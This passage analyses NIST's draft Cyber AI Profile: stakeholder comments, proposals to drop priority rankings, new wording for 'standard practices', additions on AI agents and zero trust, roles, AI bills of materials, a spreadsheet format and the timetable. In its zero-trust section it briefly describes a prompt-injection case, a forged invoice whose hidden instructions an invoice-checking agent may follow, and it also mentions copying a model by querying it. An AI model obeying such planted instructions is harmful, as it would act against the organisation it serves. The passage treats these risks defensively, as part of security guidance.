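Rasmussen's advice to log an agent's inputs, outputs and actions should be useful for years, whatever model the agent uses, but his advice to block commercial generative AI services on the company network is already wrong for a company that has a contract with one. NIST could meet much of both requests by choosing examples that describe a security task rather than a product or a current technique. But a small organisation without specialists may need to know exactly which settings to change, and that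 kind of advice goes out of date fastest.

COSAiS could cover some of the detail, but its proposed method relies on an organisation already having a security programme and having implemented the "moderate" set of controls from NIST's catalogue. Many of the small organisations that most need help will not have done so and would need something simpler, such as a few worked examples in the Profile itself.

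Rasmussen suggested revising the Profile every two years, which would make it safer to include details that go out of date. This would be difficult at NIST's current pace, since the agency had spent 21 months on the first edition by mid-November 2026. It might be more practical to keep the examples in a separate online file that NIST could update without revising the whole document.

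## How has NIST answered the comments, and what has it said about the next draft?

In spring 2026 NIST presented its proposed changes to the community of interest. It wanted to drop the priorities, reword the stock phrase about standard practices, add material on AI agents and zero trust, and publish the Profile as a spreadsheet as well as a PDF. None of these changes was final as of mid-November, because NIST had not yet released the initial public draft.

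### The spring sessions

NIST (2026) invited the public to three online sessions on 28 April, 5 May and 12 May, each lasting three hours with room for 500 participants. The first covered the priorities and the stock phrase, the second covered agents and zero trust, and the third covered the Profile's usability. Before each session, NIST published a discussion essay that summarised the comments on each topic, set out options and usually indicated which one NIST preferred.

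People could also email feedback on all three essays until 15 May, so they had less time to respond to the later ones. They had at least 17 days for the first. NIST refers to the 5 May session in the past tense in the third essay, which suggests that people had at most ten days to respond to it.

Participants answered anonymous polls during the sessions, and the published slides show the results as images without written analysis. The essays give the options NIST preferred before it heard from participants, and only the next draft will show whether their input changed those preferences.

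### Dropping the priorities

In the first essay, NIST reported that commenters found the ranking from 1 to 3 unclear. They wanted different terms, another level, better definitions and an account of how NIST had chosen the numbers. They also asked what it means when one Subcategory has different priorities in different Focus Areas. NIST offered four options:

- Keep the three levels, but define them better and apply them consistently.
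- Add a fourth level for work that has to come first, much like a prerequisite.
- Replace the priorities with a scale (minimal, significant, substantial) of how far AI changes ordinary security work.
- Have no priorities, and keep only the rationales, advice and references.

NIST preferred to have no priorities, and attributed this to "community feedback thus far". But every theme in its summary is a request to improve the priorities, not to remove them.

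The slides also presented the alternatives poorly. NIST illustrated each option with the row on identities and credentials (PR.AA-01), which has a 1 under Secure, a 2 under Defend and a 1 under Thwart. In the example with four levels, Secure has a 4 and Thwart still has a 1, with no explanation of which is more urgent. In the example with the new scale, Secure has "minimal", although its advice is specific to AI (give AI systems their own identities), while Thwart has "substantial", although its advice is that standard practices apply. These labels may have been placeholders, but the examples gave participants little reason to choose either option.

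NIST gave several reasons for its preference. Hospitals, shops and power companies use AI differently, so one ranking can't suit them all. AI also changes quickly, so today's priorities could soon be outdated. Under Defend, readers can't tell whether a number refers to the risks of AI or to the opportunities it offers. Priorities are optional in a Community Profile, and NIST has left them out of other technology profiles, such as the one on satellite networks.

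The most practical reason is that a company may follow both the Cyber AI Profile and a profile for its sector, and the two may rank the same Subcategory differently. The company then has to settle the conflict itself, and another company in the same sector may settle it differently. The two companies then lose the common view of risk that a profile is supposed to give them.

NIST also worried that a security manager might struggle to get money for something the Profile ranks last, even if it is critical to the manager's organisation. A manager could equally cite a top ranking of 1 to support a budget request.

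These reasons are much weaker for a small organisation that wants to know where to start. NIST acknowledges in the same essay that priorities can help when resources are limited. Without them, a firm with one IT employee would have to read 106 rows and work out from the text which ones are urgent. The firm could do this for vulnerability disclosures (ID.RA-08), because the Thwart cell would still mention that AI lets attackers exploit flaws quickly. It would be much harder for stored data (PR.DS-01), where the Thwart cell only refers readers to the general considerations.

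The draft already lets organisations change the priorities, which addresses most of the differences between sectors. A hospital group with a risk team can change a priority of 1 if it disagrees. Small firms can't easily rank the priorities themselves, so they would lose the most if NIST removed the rankings.

A better argument for removing the numbers is that some were hard to justify, and that a firm with no specialists is the most likely to follow a poor ranking without questioning it. NIST did not make this argument. It could drop the numbers and still publish a short list of starting points for small organisations, with a reason for each, but this was not among the options.

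NIST left open whether to keep the priority levels. It asked participants how the levels should be defined and named if they stay. Some of the suggested names, such as "Surpasses" for the top level and "Improve" for the middle one, would have done little to make the ranking clearer. In the slides for 12 May, NIST wrote only that priorities "may be removed".

### "Standard cybersecurity practices apply"

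Some commenters objected to this phrase because practices differ between organisations. According to NIST, some organisations already use the term for their own rules, and in regulated industries it may include legal requirements on safety and quality. A medical device maker and an online shop have very different practices, but each could read the phrase as approval of its own. Other commenters thought the phrase hid places where AI does change the risk.

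NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified". With this wording, NIST would not have to define a standard practice, and readers could see at once which cells have advice specific to AI. NIST kept a stock phrase because an empty cell might confuse people.

The idea behind the phrase dates to 2025, when commenters on the concept paper told NIST not to "re-invent" the wheel. A year later, NIST wrote that stakeholders had "consistently felt strongly" that it should build on what already exists, and it defended the new wording on the same grounds.

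NIST gave the example of encrypting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Encrypting a file of weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data, so the ordinary practice is enough. Commenters replied that theft of a model's weights, attacks through prompts, and problems in the training data go beyond standard controls. Some wanted minimum standards for AI in areas such as monitoring data, agents' privileges and tests after recovery.

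Both sides can be right because they are describing different tasks. Encryption protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but it doesn't stop someone from sending the running model thousands of questions and training a copy on the answers. The phrase suits a row on stored data but could mislead in a row on access or monitoring. NIST has to decide cell by cell whether it fits, and changing the wording doesn't help with that.

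NIST argued that the new wording shows traditional practices remain important for AI, but unlike the old phrase, it doesn't mention them. Someone who skips the introduction could easily conclude that the row doesn't matter. The Thwart cell in the row on identities and credentials would also have to state that there are no considerations specific to AI just before explaining that AI makes it easier to steal credentials.

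NIST considered a definition reminding organisations to apply their safeguards to AI components and their outputs and actions. It preferred one under which the existing security programme is "sufficient for AI systems and within the context of acceptable risk". The reminder would have been more useful, because a company can have good access rules and still forget to apply them to a new chatbot.

### AI agents

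In the second essay, NIST accepted that the draft needed more on agents and offered three ways to add it: a separate section, additions to every Subcategory, or additions only where agents make a significant difference. It preferred the third because it thought a separate section would be hard to apply alongside the tables, and additions to every Subcategory would give agents too much weight compared with other kinds of AI.

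The essay lists 30 possible topics under the six Functions. These are some of them:

| Function | Possible additions on agents |
|---|---|
| Govern | Set limits on autonomy; decide which actions need a person's approval |
| Identify | List the tools and outside services that agents can use |
| Protect | Use short-lived credentials; treat all content from outside as untrusted |
| Detect | Log prompts, tool calls and approvals; look for unusual sequences of actions |
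| Respond | Disable an agent's identity quickly and cut off its tools |
| Recover | Check an agent's behaviour again before restoring its access |

Several of these correspond to commenters' requests. For example, NIST suggests audit records that link an agent's actions to requests from users and other agents, which would help with the delegation tracking that ITI proposed.

At the session, NIST asked participants to choose up to three topics for each Function. Three of the Functions had only four topics, so NIST can't have learned much from those polls about what participants would leave out.

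Adding to selected Subcategories is sensible, since agents don't change every part of a security programme. But NIST didn't list the Subcategories it would select, and its example of this approach adds little about agents. NIST showed two versions of the row on identities and credentials. The version for adding to every Subcategory has separate entries on agents, including advice to keep passwords and keys in an approved vault rather than in code or prompts. The version NIST prefers omits that advice and adds only the words "including AI agents" to the same cell under Secure, though its general considerations do gain advice to restrict what an AI system can reach. If the next draft follows this example closely, commenters who wanted practical help with agents may find little of it.

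In the preferred version, the Thwart cell also includes the advice that standard practices apply while agents take defensive measures on their own "in machine speed", though few organisations would consider such autonomous defence standard practice.

Other groups at NIST are doing more detailed work on agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests commercial AI systems, received more than 500 responses to its request for information on agent security. The responses will inform a set of controls for agents, one of five documents that COSAiS planned for 2026 and early 2027. The NCCoE has a separate project on telling agents apart from people and linking agents' actions to whoever delegated them. The Profile could leave much of the detail to these projects, as long as it refers readers to them.

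### Zero trust

Zero trust is an approach to security that checks every request for access, even those from inside the organisation's network, and grants only the access the task needs. For example, a company with an agent that compares invoices with orders could let it read two folders for ten minutes instead of giving it a permanent password for the finance system.

Commenters thought the draft should apply these principles more consistently. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*, for example, suggested aligning AI identity management with zero trust.

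NIST considered referring readers to its existing publications, one of which already maps zero trust to the CSF, or adding a short section on zero trust. As with agents, it preferred to add advice to selected Subcategories, where readers would find it beside the outcome it supports. These could include Subcategories on access control, data security, monitoring and risk management.

This would meet the Coalition's request, and the existing mapping should make it fairly easy. But zero trust mainly limits the damage an agent can do and can't by itself keep the agent from misusing the access it has. If a forged invoice contains hidden instructions, the agent may follow them while staying within its two folders. NIST's list for agents covers this risk separately, with recommended checks on outside content and sensitive actions.

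### Roles and the supply chain

NIST began the third session with who is responsible for what. It proposed naming four roles from the AI RMF in the tables: developers, deployers, governance (senior managers and the board) and end users. This would partly meet Rasmussen's and ITI's requests for labels, and a company could use the labels to show an auditor that someone is responsible for each task. NIST warned that they might add complexity and make the Profile seem rigid. The roles also need to be separated more clearly, because NIST gives end users as an example of deployers but also lists them as a separate role.

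For the AI supply chain, NIST preferred a separate section or appendix that would emphasise where models and data come from. A week earlier, it had rejected a separate section on agents because such a section might be hard to apply. The same objection seems to hold here, although according to NIST's slides, this option would also highlight the supply chain in the tables.

Commenters disagreed about AI bills of materials. Some needed them for audits, while others wanted NIST to leave them out because the standards and tools are immature. NIST sided with the first group and proposed a minimum list of contents to supplement existing software inventories. The 14 suggested items include the model's version, the data used to adapt it, its system prompts and its test results. The list is long for a minimum, and suppliers may not want to disclose some of this information. NIST noted that the effort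 might "somewhat distract" from the purpose of the Profile.

### A spreadsheet beside the PDF

In answer to the requests for a filterable, machine-readable version, NIST proposed an Excel workbook, which users can convert to other formats. It compared five layouts:

| Layout | Readers it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Same tables as the PDF | People used to the preliminary draft | Each cell mixes several kinds of information, so it is hard to filter |
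| One sheet for each Focus Area | People interested in a single Focus Area | No easy way to compare Focus Areas |
| One sheet, with a column for each kind of information | People who want to filter, compare or export | A lot of sideways scrolling |
| A combined sheet plus one for each Focus Area (NIST's preference) | Both of the previous groups | Scrolling in the combined sheet |
| One sheet, with a row for each kind of information | People who want everything on one Subcategory in view | Harder to filter and export |

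NIST's choice is easy to defend, because readers can ignore the sheets they don't need. The small firm from earlier could open only the sheet on Thwart. However, one of the examples for the separate sheets shows Defend sorted by priority, which would be impossible if NIST drops the priorities. A workbook would also be easy to reissue, which weakens NIST's argument that priorities would make the Profile go out of date.

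NIST plans to release the workbook with the final PDF, so reviewers of the initial public draft may have to work from another long PDF. However, they could give better advice on the workbook if they had one to try.

### The timetable and current status

When NIST released the preliminary draft in December 2025, it planned to publish the initial public draft in 2026. It gave no more precise date in the material for the spring sessions. The roadmap in the NIST slides lists the remaining steps without dates: an initial public draft, a third public workshop, a possible second public draft (marked "2PD?") and the final Profile. On 12 May, NIST said its next steps were to incorporate what it had learned and complete the initial public draft.

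On 14 November 2026, the NIST project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no draft after the preliminary one. This was nine and a half months after the comment period closed and six months after the last session. In 2025, NIST took only about three and a half months to go from the last summer session to the preliminary draft. The status may be somewhat out of date. NIST had edited the page since late September to replace "AI" with "SI", but it could have done that without checking the status.

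At that point, a release before the end of the year was still possible. The final Profile is very unlikely before 2027, because NIST must first collect comments on the initial public draft, and it allowed 45 days for comments in the last round.

Two other NIST drafts from the second half of 2026 are easy to mistake for the next version of the Profile. In August, Vance (2026), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*, reported on a preliminary draft about using AI for CSF analysis and reporting, whereas the Profile covers the security risks and uses of AI itself. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report, open for comment until 18 December, that classifies attacks on AI systems, particularly agents, and ways to reduce the harm. The preliminary draft of the Profile cites the 2025 edition of this report. NIST could use the new edition's glossary of security terms to start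 filling the Profile's empty glossary.
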